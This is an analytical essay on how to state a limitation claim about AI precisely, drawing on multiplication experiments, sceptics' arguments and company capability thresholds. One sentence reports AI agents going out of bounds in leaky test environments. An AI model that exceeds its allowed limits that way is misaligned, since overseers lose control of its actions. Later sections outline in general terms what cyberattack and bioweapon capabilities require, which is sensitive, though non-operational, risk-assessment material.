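# How to specify a fundamental limitation on AI systems that would rule out dangerous capabilities

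## What it means to say that AI faces a fundamental limitation

A limitation claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that every AI system of a stated kind will fail at a stated task, for a reason that more engineering of the same kind cannot remove. Some rest on mathematical proofs, some on experiments, and some on a view of what intelligence is. These claims matter to the debate about AI risk because people infer from them that AI systems can never have certain dangerous capabilities, and so nobody needs to prepare for them. A dangerous capability is an ability that would let an AI system, or someone using it, cause very large harm, for example by designing a biological weapon.

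Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, describe this inference from impossibility as common among sceptics. They distinguish it from the argument that the danger is too far off to deserve work now, and they count both as mistakes. That seems too harsh on the inference from impossibility, which is sound if the ability is impossible and the danger requires it. The problem is usually that sceptics are too confident that the ability is impossible. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also make this point, noting that much of what AI does today would have looked impossible a generation ago.

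### How the systems work

Most of the systems in this debate are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a connection strength, called a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. A program sets the weights during training. It feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

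A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The leading ones are transformers, which use a mechanism called "attention" to identify which parts of the input are relevant to the part being processed. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and it produces one token. To write a paragraph, the model runs hundreds of times, each time with the tokens it has already produced added to the input.

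The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass contains the same number of successive steps whether the question is easy or hard. A model can take more steps by producing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it writes on the way to an answer and then takes in as input. Each extra token adds one more step of computation (Wei, 2026, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*). Language models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

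Developers also build agents, in which ordinary software runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools such as a web browser, a store of notes and a computer on which it can run programs. A statement may therefore be true of a single forward pass but false of the same model with a chain of thought, or true of the model alone but false of an agent that can use a calculator.

### Four statements that sound alike

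When people say that AI "can't do" something, they may mean that today's models fail at it, that progress on it is slow, that the current method will never do it, or that no machine ever will. Multiplying two four-digit numbers is a convenient test case because some of these claims can clearly be true of it while others are false.

Today's models fail at this kind of multiplication, or did recently. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) cite work in which GPT-4 and a 90-billion-weight version of Llama gave wrong answers. They also trained a small two-layer transformer on 80,800 problems paired with their answers, and it got fewer than 1% of new problems right. However, they note that some recent commercial models do multiply correctly, possibly by calling a tool. The failure is therefore specific to the models tested, the test conditions and the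 date.

Progress on the task could also look slow. When Bai and colleagues enlarged their network to twelve layers, it still scored about 1%, so a plot of accuracy against size would have been flat. But this shows only that enlarging the network didn't help with one approach, and people can try others.

"A transformer trained only on problems and their answers will never learn to multiply" is a limitation claim. It includes the word "never" and names a kind of system, and Bai and colleagues give a reason for it, which is that the middle digits of a product depend on many pairs of input digits at once. In their experiments, training quickly got the first and last digits right, then stalled where no small adjustment to the weights led to the middle ones. The evidence is good for small networks but weaker for large ones, since Bai and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which a two-billion-weight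 model reached 95%. They present that figure as a plateau, though it is slightly at odds with the remark that scaling does not help.

"No machine will ever multiply four-digit numbers" is a limitation claim too, and a pocket calculator refutes it. So do some neural networks. Wei arranged the digits of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a network with only 321 weights to apply one small local rule to the grid repeatedly. After training on numbers with two to six binary digits, the network multiplied correctly at every length Wei tried, up to 4,096 digits. Transformers given the same grid failed on numbers longer than those in training. Wei concludes that the difficulty people had blamed on multiplication came from the method.

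Only the claims about the present method and about all machines are limitation claims, because only they rule out success next year through more of the same work. A limit on all machines is much harder to establish because it must rule out every method, while a limit on the present method leaves all others open, including small variations on it.

In real disputes, people slide without noticing from saying that current AI cannot do something to saying that AI never could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, lists tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not perform, including solving maths and science problems that require novel insight. The list describes the systems of its day, and anyone who read it as a list of fundamental limits would have been wrong within ten months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic,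 announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had found working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day.

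It is difficult to prove with confidence that a system cannot do a given task, according to the same assessment, because results depend so much on the wording of the prompt and the choice of test questions.

People mistake slow progress for a limit in much the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a scenario from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which AI progress stalls before 2030 because existing approaches "hit fundamental limits". One possible cause it gives is a large drop in investment, which would slow progress but could be reversed. The scenario draws a comparison with the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off at about 500 knots around 1960. Concorde later flew at twice that speed, so airlines stayed near 500 knots for practical reasons, mostly cost and noise, rather than because of a physical limit.

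Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a genuine limitation claim when he says that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), gives his arithmetic. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes and describes as nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly the same amount of data through sight alone, at about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve. The comparison suggests that text is a small part of what there is to learn from. It does not by itself identify a task at which a text-trained model must fail, since a byte of text and a byte of vision may differ greatly in how useful they are for learning.

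LeCun's "never" applies to one method. As Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun left Meta to build an alternative, "world models", at a new company. LeCun's well-known calm about AI risk also may not follow from the claim about text. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun attributed recent incidents of AI agents going out of bounds to poor human oversight and "leaky" test environments. Someone who thought language models had no limits could equally blame careless engineering for those incidents.

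*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a more formal claim. It argues from computability theory, information theory and learning theory that five failings of large language models, including hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and degraded reasoning, persist however large the models become. This claim has the right form because it specifies a kind of system and gives a reason for the limitation. But it may not rule out danger, since a model that can never entirely avoid false statements might still be right often enough to help someone build a weapon.

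### What a limitation does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives some dangerous capability a 20% chance of existing by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2050, assuming nothing fundamental stands in the way. The forecaster then learns that today's models fail at something the capability requires. The forecaster might expect engineers to need five extra years to fix this, or might instead see a 50% chance that no possible system could have the missing ability. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general.

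| Forecaster's belief | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2045 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stands in the way | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| A present failure costs five years | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Even odds of a limit on every system | 20% | 30% | 35% | 40% |

If F(t) is the probability of the capability by date t when no limit exists, a delay of d years changes it to F(t − d), while a probability q that the limit is real changes it to (1 − q)F(t). The two forecasts agree for 2035. After that, the delayed forecast rises back towards the original, while the forecast with a possible limit stays permanently at half the original. This is why it would be so valuable to learn of a true limitation, and why mistaking a present failure for one is a serious error.

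A limit that applies only to the present method mostly causes a delay of unknown length, because people can change the method. Forecasters who believe in such limits tend to treat them as delays. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, write that the central disagreement in the field is arguably whether larger versions of current systems will suffice for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Those who think larger versions won't suffice mostly give later dates, some in the 2030s and 2040s and others in the 2050s or beyond. LeCun, who is among them, said in 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

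Sarma and colleagues also describe a stronger version, in which current systems could not even invent the methods that would replace them, so people would have to. That would make the delay longer, perhaps much longer. Although the difference between a long delay and a permanent barrier may hardly matter to anyone planning over the next five years, even this version sets no upper limit on the probability.

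The lower forecast holds at every date only if the limit covers every system that anyone might build. The dangerous capability must also require the ability said to be missing, an assumption this report calls the necessity premise. The first questions about any limitation claim are therefore which computations it rules out, for which systems, and whether the dangerous capability requires those computations.

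### Two meanings of "ruled out"

A network has a representational limit if no setting of its weights can compute a function, and a learning limit if suitable weights exist but training fails to find them with feasible amounts of data and computation. The multiplication experiment distinguishes the two. Bai and colleagues took the same two-layer design that had scored under 1% and changed how they trained it. The training examples at first included the working as well as the answer, and the researchers deleted a few more tokens of the working at each stage until only the problem and the answer remained. The network then solved all 1,000 test problems without visible working.

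So two layers were enough to represent the multiplication, at least on those problems, and the ordinary training procedure had not found the weights. In another run Bai and colleagues left out the working altogether and added a training signal that rewarded the network for keeping track of a running sum. That reached 99%. A learning limit lasts only until someone thinks of a better way to train, whereas no training removes a representational limit, and one has to change the network or give it more steps. (The dispute over *a review of the bio anchors report*, an essay from 2022, was partly about which functions training can find in feedforward networks, the kind in which data pass through the layers once.)

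The other ambiguity is which inputs the statement covers. A worst-case statement is about the hardest possible inputs, so a single failure makes "it always succeeds" false. An average-case statement is about inputs drawn from a stated distribution, such as four-digit numbers picked at random. The perfect score on 1,000 held-out problems is an average-case result. A network that got 243,000 of the 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers wrong would still have about a 5% chance of answering 1,000 random problems without an error.

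A proof that no system of some kind can solve every instance of a problem does not rule out a system of that kind that solves nearly all the instances people encounter. For example, a program that finds flaws in a fair share of the software people use would be enough for someone who wants to break into computers, even if it could not find the flaws in every piece of software.

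## What a complete claim must state

The claim "AI cannot find security flaws in software" is too vague to help anyone decide what to prepare for. It doesn't specify which AI systems it covers, which software, how often the systems fail or how much help they get. A complete claim must specify these and a few other details, which the table lists. The example in the table is invented, with arbitrary figures, and is very likely false.

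| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System class | Transformer language models working alone, with no tools, stored notes or human help |
| Task and distribution of cases | Find a flaw that lets an outsider take control, in a program picked at random from the thousand most widely used |
| Level of success | At most 1% of programs |
| Resources allowed | Training on at most 100 trillion tokens, then one attempt of at most a million tokens per program |
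| Period covered | Until the end of 2030 |
| Reason for the limit | The text of a program does not show what the program does when it runs |
| Unproved assumptions | Published text contains too few records of programs running for a model to learn from them |
| Necessity premise | No system can take over computers on a large scale unless it succeeds on more than 1% of these programs |

The argument from such a limitation to safety then has this form:

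1. For every system S in class C that uses at most resources R, the probability that S succeeds on a case drawn from D is at most p.
2. Any system with dangerous capability K succeeds on cases drawn from D more often than p.
3. So no system in C that uses at most R has K.

S is any single system, and C is the system class. The distribution D is a rule for picking cases, here "choose one of the thousand programs at random". R caps the resources the system may use in training and on each case. The number p is the highest success rate the claim allows, 0.01 in the example. K is the ability to take over computers on a large scale. In symbols, line 1 is Pr(S succeeds on x) ≤ p for every S in C within R, where x is a case drawn from D.

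The argument is valid, which means that line 3 must be true if lines 1 and 2 are. Suppose some system in C, using no more than R, had K. Line 2 implies that it would succeed more often than p, but line 1 implies that it would not. These conclusions contradict each other, so no such system exists.

Line 2 is the necessity premise. The reason for the limit and the unproved assumptions are not part of the argument itself, but they are the grounds for believing line 1. If line 1 depends on an assumption, so does the conclusion. The period covered restricts C and R to the systems and resources that exist by a given date. It matters most when a claim is about "feasible" training, because more training becomes feasible as computers get cheaper.

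### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, are unusually careful to specify which systems their claim covers. They argue that a language model cannot learn meaning, and by "language model" they mean any system trained only to predict strings of text. They exclude models also trained on reading-comprehension questions, because such data carry some information about meaning, and they grant that a system given photographs or human feedback might learn some meaning too. One of their tests is to train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without showing it any program's inputs or outputs, and then ask it what a program outputs. They expect it to fail, because the code alone contains no information about how to execute it.

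Even if they are right, the same model can run the program and read off the result once someone connects it to a computer. So an argument that starts from bare models and concludes something about everything people build from them is invalid, because C changes partway through. Human help has the same effect. A model that could never carry out an attack by itself may supply the one step that a competent person was missing, and the system to worry about is the model and the person together.

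It is also easy to confuse "some" with "every". Line 1 needs the claim that every training procedure leads this network to fail. This is much stronger than the claim that some training set does, which is nearly always true because one can train a network on wrong answers. In the multiplication experiment by Bai and colleagues, for example, the same two-layer network failed after ordinary training but succeeded once the researchers changed the training examples.

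A claim must also state whether all systems fail on the same case or each fails on some case, which may differ from system to system. For every burglar there may be a lock he cannot pick, but it doesn't follow that some lock defeats all burglars, let alone that it is the one on your front door. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds this mistake in a claimed proof by van Rooij and colleagues that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable (solvable in principle, but only with resources that grow too fast for large cases). As Guerzhoy reads it, the proof shows that every learning procedure fails on some distribution, but the conclusion requires every procedure to fail on the distribution of human behaviour.

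A claim that AI cannot do something must state what level of success it rules out, because "cannot" could otherwise mean anything from "never" to "not every time". Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, conclude that no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence. Their argument depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one instance for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many instances at once. As an example of a non-ergodic process, they borrow a gamble that multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, but a single player who keeps going typically loses about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9.

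Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the data a system receives in use never come from quite the same distribution as its training data. They reasonably conclude that a low training error provides "no guarantee as to future performance", but they then infer that general intelligence is impossible for machines, even though the lack of a guarantee does not limit how often a system succeeds. Weather forecasts, for example, have no guarantee but are usually right. Landgrebe and Smith also grant that mathematics can model complex systems partially and for limited purposes, and designing a weapon might be one of those purposes. To complete the claim, they would have to name a task and explain why the success rate on it stays below some p. They come closest when they predict that machines will fail tests made of constantly renewed material absent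 from their training data.

The success rate p must also be the same in both premises. If a theorem shows that a class of systems succeeds at most half the time, but the danger requires success only one time in ten, then a system that succeeds 30% of the time is consistent with the theorem and still dangerous.

R has to include the number of attempts, because repeated attempts can make success likely even when p is low. A system that succeeds on 5% of its tries will succeed at least once in fifty independent tries about 92% of the time. If it is easy to check which try worked, as it often is with software, the 5% figure provides little assurance.

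When people repeat a result, its unproved assumptions are what they most easily leave out. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) set a good example in *Impossibility Results in AI*. They survey several dozen impossibility results and mark which ones have proofs and under what conditions. One result about control holds "under perfect information and infinite speed". They mark Yampolskiy's own argument that AI is uncontrollable as not rigorous, and as holding under degenerate conditions (extreme special cases).

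### Five reasons why a system might fail

How broad a class of systems a claim can cover depends on the reason for the limit. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses the theory of computation to sort sceptical arguments about language models into five types by their reasons. The first two columns of the table below paraphrase Guerzhoy, and the third adds what developers could still try if the claim were true.

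| Reason | What the sceptic holds | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputability | No computer program can do the task, however long it runs | Programs that handle most cases |
| Intractability | A program could do it, but not with practical amounts of time or memory | Small cases, special cases and approximate answers |
| Unlearnability | A practical program exists, but training cannot find it from feasible amounts of data | Other data, other training methods, or writing the program by hand |
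| Insufficient representational capacity | The network cannot compute the function under any weights | A different network, more steps, or tools |
| Category error | The task is not a computation at all | Depends on whether the claim predicts any failure |

If a task is uncomputable, the system class C can include every computer and the resource limit R can be unlimited. An intractability result can also cover every computer, but only within a stated R. Representational limits apply to particular kinds of network. A learning limit depends on the network, the data and the training procedure, so C must specify all three.

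Guerzhoy separates claims that a task *is* uncomputable or intractable, which need a proof, from claims that it *may be*, which are conjectures or intuitions. Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that the Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform" counts as an "is" claim about computability. So does the argument from Gödel's theorems when people make it directly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a "may be" claim when he argued that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, roughly that of working out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. The general problem is intractable, but nobody supposes that people solve it exactly every time, so it is unclear whether a machine would have to.

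A "may be" in the premises passes into the conclusion, so a conjectured limit lowers the probability of the danger without excluding it.

Even limitations stated as fact often depend on unproved assumptions. Many intractability and learnability arguments assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy warns that the assumption may beg the question here. Evolution, a physical process, produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or the Earth was exponentially lucky.

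I think that dilemma is too stark. Intractability describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, and a single problem of fixed size can require a great deal of resources and still get solved once in four billion years.

 Still, the existence of people does count against the claim that nothing physical could produce human-level language at an affordable cost.

### Parrots, world models and Chomsky

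The best-known sceptical phrase, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities and without reference to meaning. Guerzhoy reads this as an analogy with n-gram models, an older technology that predicts each word from the previous few words, usually five or fewer. An n-gram model cannot add two arbitrary whole numbers, because if the numbers are long enough, the digits it needs are not among those few words. Guerzhoy therefore classes the parrot argument as an argument about representational capacity.

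The argument is sound for n-gram models. It applies to transformers only if they share the weakness, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues themselves point out that transformers take in much longer stretches of text. The phrase has also come to cover other claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts at least seven. One is that language models are just Markov chains, in which the next step depends only on the present state. Another, which is testable, is that their apparent skill will collapse on unfamiliar inputs. A third is that they cannot take part in reasoning because nobody can hold them to account. The essay objects that critics who lose the argument over one version can move to another without admitting it.

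The essay rejects the Markov version too quickly. A model with a limited context window is strictly a Markov chain if each possible content of the window counts as a state. But there are so many possible states that calling it one rules out almost nothing.

Some people who use the phrase have since narrowed the class of systems it covers. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) argues that the term described models trained only to predict the next token, and that today's models are nothing like them. According to the LessWrong essay, Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, now excludes "AI systems" from the term. Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* describes a similar exclusion for agents. These changes make the claim easier to defend, but they also leave out the systems most likely to be dangerous.

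LeCun argues that human-level ability requires a world model and that language models do not have one. A world model predicts the state of the world after an action, so a system can plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. Brown University (2026) reports a lecture in which LeCun proposed training such models on images, video, audio and scientific data. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes LeCun saying at a conference that summer that language models are "completely useless, essentially" with signals such as video from industrial sensors. LeCun thinks this explains why there are no fully self-driving cars or domestic robots. But LeCun also granted that language models can write code, so a failure with video does not rule out a danger that requires only code.

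Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causation, argued in 2018 that intelligence requires reasoning about interventions, or what would happen if someone changed something. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Guerzhoy classifies both Pearl's and LeCun's arguments as implicit claims about learnability, because neither researcher gives a reason why a large network could not represent a world model.

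The label "unlearnability" fits Pearl's argument badly, because Guerzhoy defines it as failure with feasible amounts of data, which suggests that more data might help. A learner that sees only barometer readings and weather reports cannot tell from them which causes which, however many it sees. Brcic and Yampolskiy, who classify impossibility results by mechanism, have a better category called indistinguishability, in which different underlying structures produce the same data, so no amount of data can separate them. Bender and Koller's argument also belongs in this category, since they insist that the amount of text is irrelevant.

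Data from interventions helps in such cases, so we need to check whether the systems in C lack it. Text from the internet includes many reports of experiments in which somebody intervened. An agent that runs programs also makes its own interventions and sees the results.

Noam Chomsky and two co-authors made several arguments in the *New York Times* in 2023, which Guerzhoy puts under different headings. They suggest that models may misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people, when it means that nobody can reason with him. Guerzhoy classes this as a claim about representational capacity. The claim specifies a task that anyone can test, but it gives only one sentence rather than a distribution of cases.

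They also contrast language models with a child, who learns a language quickly from very little data. This may be a learnability argument, and it shows why R matters. It may well be true that no language model would learn English from what a child hears. But developers train on trillions of tokens, so a claim that sets R at what a child gets rules out none of the models they build.

The op-ed's remarks on morality are harder to classify. Chomsky and his co-authors write that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking and that programs like ChatGPT cannot balance creativity with constraint. This could mean that no such program will produce text that looks like the result of moral thought, which would be a claim about behaviour. Guerzhoy thinks a more charitable reading is that the op-ed is making a category-error argument, in which moral thinking is not the sort of thing a program does.

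### Why so many arguments come down to learning

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments reduce to learnability, including some that seem to be about something stronger. This is partly because Guerzhoy by default reads the claim that language models lack some mechanism as a claim about learning. The basis for this reading is the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network with one layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes.

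The theorems let the network grow as needed, so they do not show that a network of a given size can compute everything. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorems also do not show that training will find the right weights. Although they think AGI is mathematically impossible, Landgrebe and Smith accept that representational capacity "is not the bottleneck". Because even these sceptics accept this, Guerzhoy's finding looks like more than a product of the rule.

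Whether a limit depends on data and training methods matters for forecasts, because developers change these most often. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" and recorded five completions. Four gave wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five), and the fifth gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". Guerzhoy classes this as a learnability argument and notes the success of GPT-3, a larger model of the same kind released in 2020. Either GPT-2 had not reached the limits of scale, or models can learn something like a world model of arithmetic from text.

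Guerzhoy admits that translating informal arguments into formal ones loses nuance, but calls this "both a limitation and a feature", since a theory with too much nuance can be reconciled with any evidence. The taxonomy restates every argument as a claim about human-level language generation, which Guerzhoy concedes is hard to define. This limits what the claims can show about danger, because a system could fall well short of that level and still find flaws in software. Even after proving one of these claims, one would still have to establish the necessity premise.

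### Claims that predict no failure

Someone who makes a category-error claim may grant that a machine behaves exactly as if it understood. In the standard example, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a person who speaks no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules from a library of books. The answers look like those of a fluent speaker, but Searle holds that nothing in the room understands them.

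Suppose that is right, and consider a human expert with dangerous capability K and a machine whose behaviour nobody can tell apart from the expert's. The two succeed equally often on every distribution of cases. If K is the ability to design pathogens, for example, the machine's pathogens are as infectious as the expert's, even if the machine understands no biology. By the necessity premise, the expert succeeds more often than p. The machine therefore does too, and the limitation is false of it. This holds for any choice of D and p, so no version of the claim can exclude the danger.

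The same sentence can be a claim about behaviour or about understanding. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, Bender said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. Read literally, this sets the success rate p at the rate of guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options. Models that pass bar exams show that this is false. Bender may instead mean that nothing in the process is directed at truth. That could be true at any success rate, so it doesn't rule out any dangerous capability.

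People who defend such claims mostly have other purposes. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) explains that people make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it, even when a machine produced the text. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Denying that the machine understands guards against this habit. Bender also wants people to remain answerable for decisions that an organisation hands to software, such as who receives social benefits.

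Another purpose is scientific. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Pinker separates the question of whether people think as these models do from that of how to build better AI. A model could be a poor theory of the human mind and still be very capable. Bender (2026), in lecture slides, makes a moral objection, that comparing language models with deafblind people dehumanises the people.

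None of this is meant to reassure anyone about safety. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that the absence of meaning can lead to harm. They warn that extremists could fill recruitment forums with fluent text that a model generates without regard to whether it is true.

A sceptic who wants to rule out a danger has to name a task that a system would fail for lack of understanding. Bender and Koller do this with a story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns to predict the messages and then impersonates one of the correspondents. It manages small talk, but when the woman at the other end writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful answer because it has never connected the words with things. Bender and Koller put a similar request to GPT-2, a test that anyone can repeat on a newer model. One reply advised holding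 the sticks overhead, after which "your heart will stop and you will not feel fear".

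## Finding what a dangerous capability needs

A sceptic who has found a task that AI systems fail at still has to show that the danger depends on that task. People rarely argue for this necessity premise. They notice that human experts use some ability, such as intuition, and assume that a machine doing the same work would need it too. It is safer to start from the danger and work back:

1. Take a written definition of the dangerous capability.
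2. List in general terms the abilities it requires.
3. Ask of each ability whether a tool, a human partner, many repeated attempts or a different kind of AI system could supply it.
4. Keep only the abilities that nothing can replace.

If the ability said to be missing is still on the list at the end, the necessity premise holds.

The last step is harder than it looks, because there is usually more than one way to do something. Someone who cannot swim can cross a river by boat or walk to the next bridge. If route i to the capability requires the set of abilities Aᵢ, then the abilities that every route requires are the intersection A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ, where n is the number of routes. This list is always provisional, because nobody can be sure of having thought of every route, and a new route can remove abilities from the list but never add any.

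### The thresholds in company frameworks

The largest AI developers publish frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for extra precautions. These thresholds are good starting points because both sides of an argument can look up the wording. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical levels as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm, but the levels themselves mostly describe results. For example, a model reaches the cyberattack level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google doesn't specify what the model must be able to do to help that much.

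OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is more specific. It says a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human involvement, or devise a novel attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only the goal.

For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The higher one covers new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model to do what would otherwise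 require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, whereas Google compares its models with a world without generative AI.

Anthropic treats automated AI research as dangerous because it could bring on all the other threats very quickly. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double speed would have to multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic warns that doubling each researcher's productivity need not double the speed of progress.

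### Looking for substitutes

To meet OpenAI's first cyber condition, a system has to read large amounts of code, guess where flaws might be, check those guesses, combine flaws into a working attack, and keep going without help. Anthropic's lower biological threshold involves accurate scientific knowledge, advice a beginner can follow, some troubleshooting skill, laboratory work, and the means to pay for the work and keep it secret. To replace a company's research staff, AI systems would have to choose questions, run experiments, judge the results, and coordinate many projects over months or years.

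Tools can supply some of what a dangerous capability needs. For example, a model can run a program instead of reading the code to work out what it does. Google expects faster AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", and it tries to test models with the kinds of software and extra computation that people would add in practice.

Whether a capability can count as dangerous when it relies on human help depends on how the company words its threshold. Anthropic's biological thresholds are about helping people, so they assume someone who can do the physical work. OpenAI's first cyber condition excludes human help. A proof that no AI system could complete a serious cyberattack without a person stepping in once would show that no model can meet that condition. It would offer a hospital little reassurance, since criminals can step in once.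 A system that needed their help could still reach Google's threshold, which covers help to human attackers.

Repeated attempts can make up for unreliability, but only when someone can tell that an attempt failed and the failure doesn't prevent another try. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If it notices each failure and can retry that step once, the chance of failing the same step twice is 0.01², and it finishes the job 99% of the time. So a sceptic who points to a high error rate needs to show that the errors are hard to notice or impossible to undo.

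A different kind of AI system may also supply the missing part. For example, language models are poor at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, but AlphaFold, a neural network built for that purpose, is very good at it, and an agent can call it like any other program. A claim about language models would need a separate argument to cover a language model that uses AlphaFold.

### Six abilities that AI is said to lack

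The table applies the procedure to six abilities that sceptics often say machines lack. The columns use OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack, Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons, and Anthropic's condition that AI could replace its research staff. The entries are judgements, and some could change if somebody found another way to reach a threshold.

| Ability | Cyberattack | Help with biological weapons | Automated AI research |
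|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Running the program can replace part of it | The user has some, but the advice must still be right | Experiments can replace part of it |
| Consciousness | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Perfect reliability | Not needed if the system can test its work first | Not needed, but a beginner may miss errors | Not needed, since most research ideas fail anyway |
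| Originality | The flaws must be new, but the type of flaw may be familiar | Not needed for known weapons | Probably needed |
| Learning on the job | Written notes may be enough | The user can learn | May be needed, unless retraining can replace it |
| Physical skill | Not needed | Needed, but the user supplies it | Hardly needed |

No column includes consciousness or the kind of understanding that Searle's Chinese room lacks, because neither affects how often a system succeeds. The row for understanding covers only the sense that affects behaviour, such as knowing what a piece of code will do.

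Most of these capabilities don't require originality either. A model can meet OpenAI's cyber threshold by inventing a novel strategy or by finding unknown flaws in many systems, and finding flaws may take only a familiar method repeated many times. Anthropic's lower biological threshold covers weapons that people already know how to make. AI systems might even double the rate of progress in AI research by testing existing ideas faster, without replacing any researchers. A proof that AI cannot be original would matter mainly for creating new kinds of weapons and for replacing all the researchers at a company.

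OpenAI has begun to test for originality directly. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exploratory test in which a model develops new methods for prediction problems in biology, such as how stable a protein will be. The graders score each method's novelty separately from its accuracy, so sceptics can say which of the two they expect to stay low. In another test, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. This test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which the model cannot look up, though 21 is too few to settle much.

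Learning on the job is the hardest entry to fill in. A year-long research project produces a great deal of knowledge that nobody had at the start, and notes may not be able to hold all of it. But a company that automates its research would also be training new models, and each could learn from the work of the one before it.

### Chess without general intelligence

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat every human player. He expected that a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which could not hold a conversation, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second.

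Hofstadter may well have been right about how people play chess. They look at few positions and choose them using general abilities that they also use for other things, partly because they cannot examine 200 million positions a second. But Deep Blue achieved the same result with fast search, without acquiring what Hofstadter thought it would need. The argument from human experts fails in general because it starts from how people do a task, and a machine may be able to do it another way.

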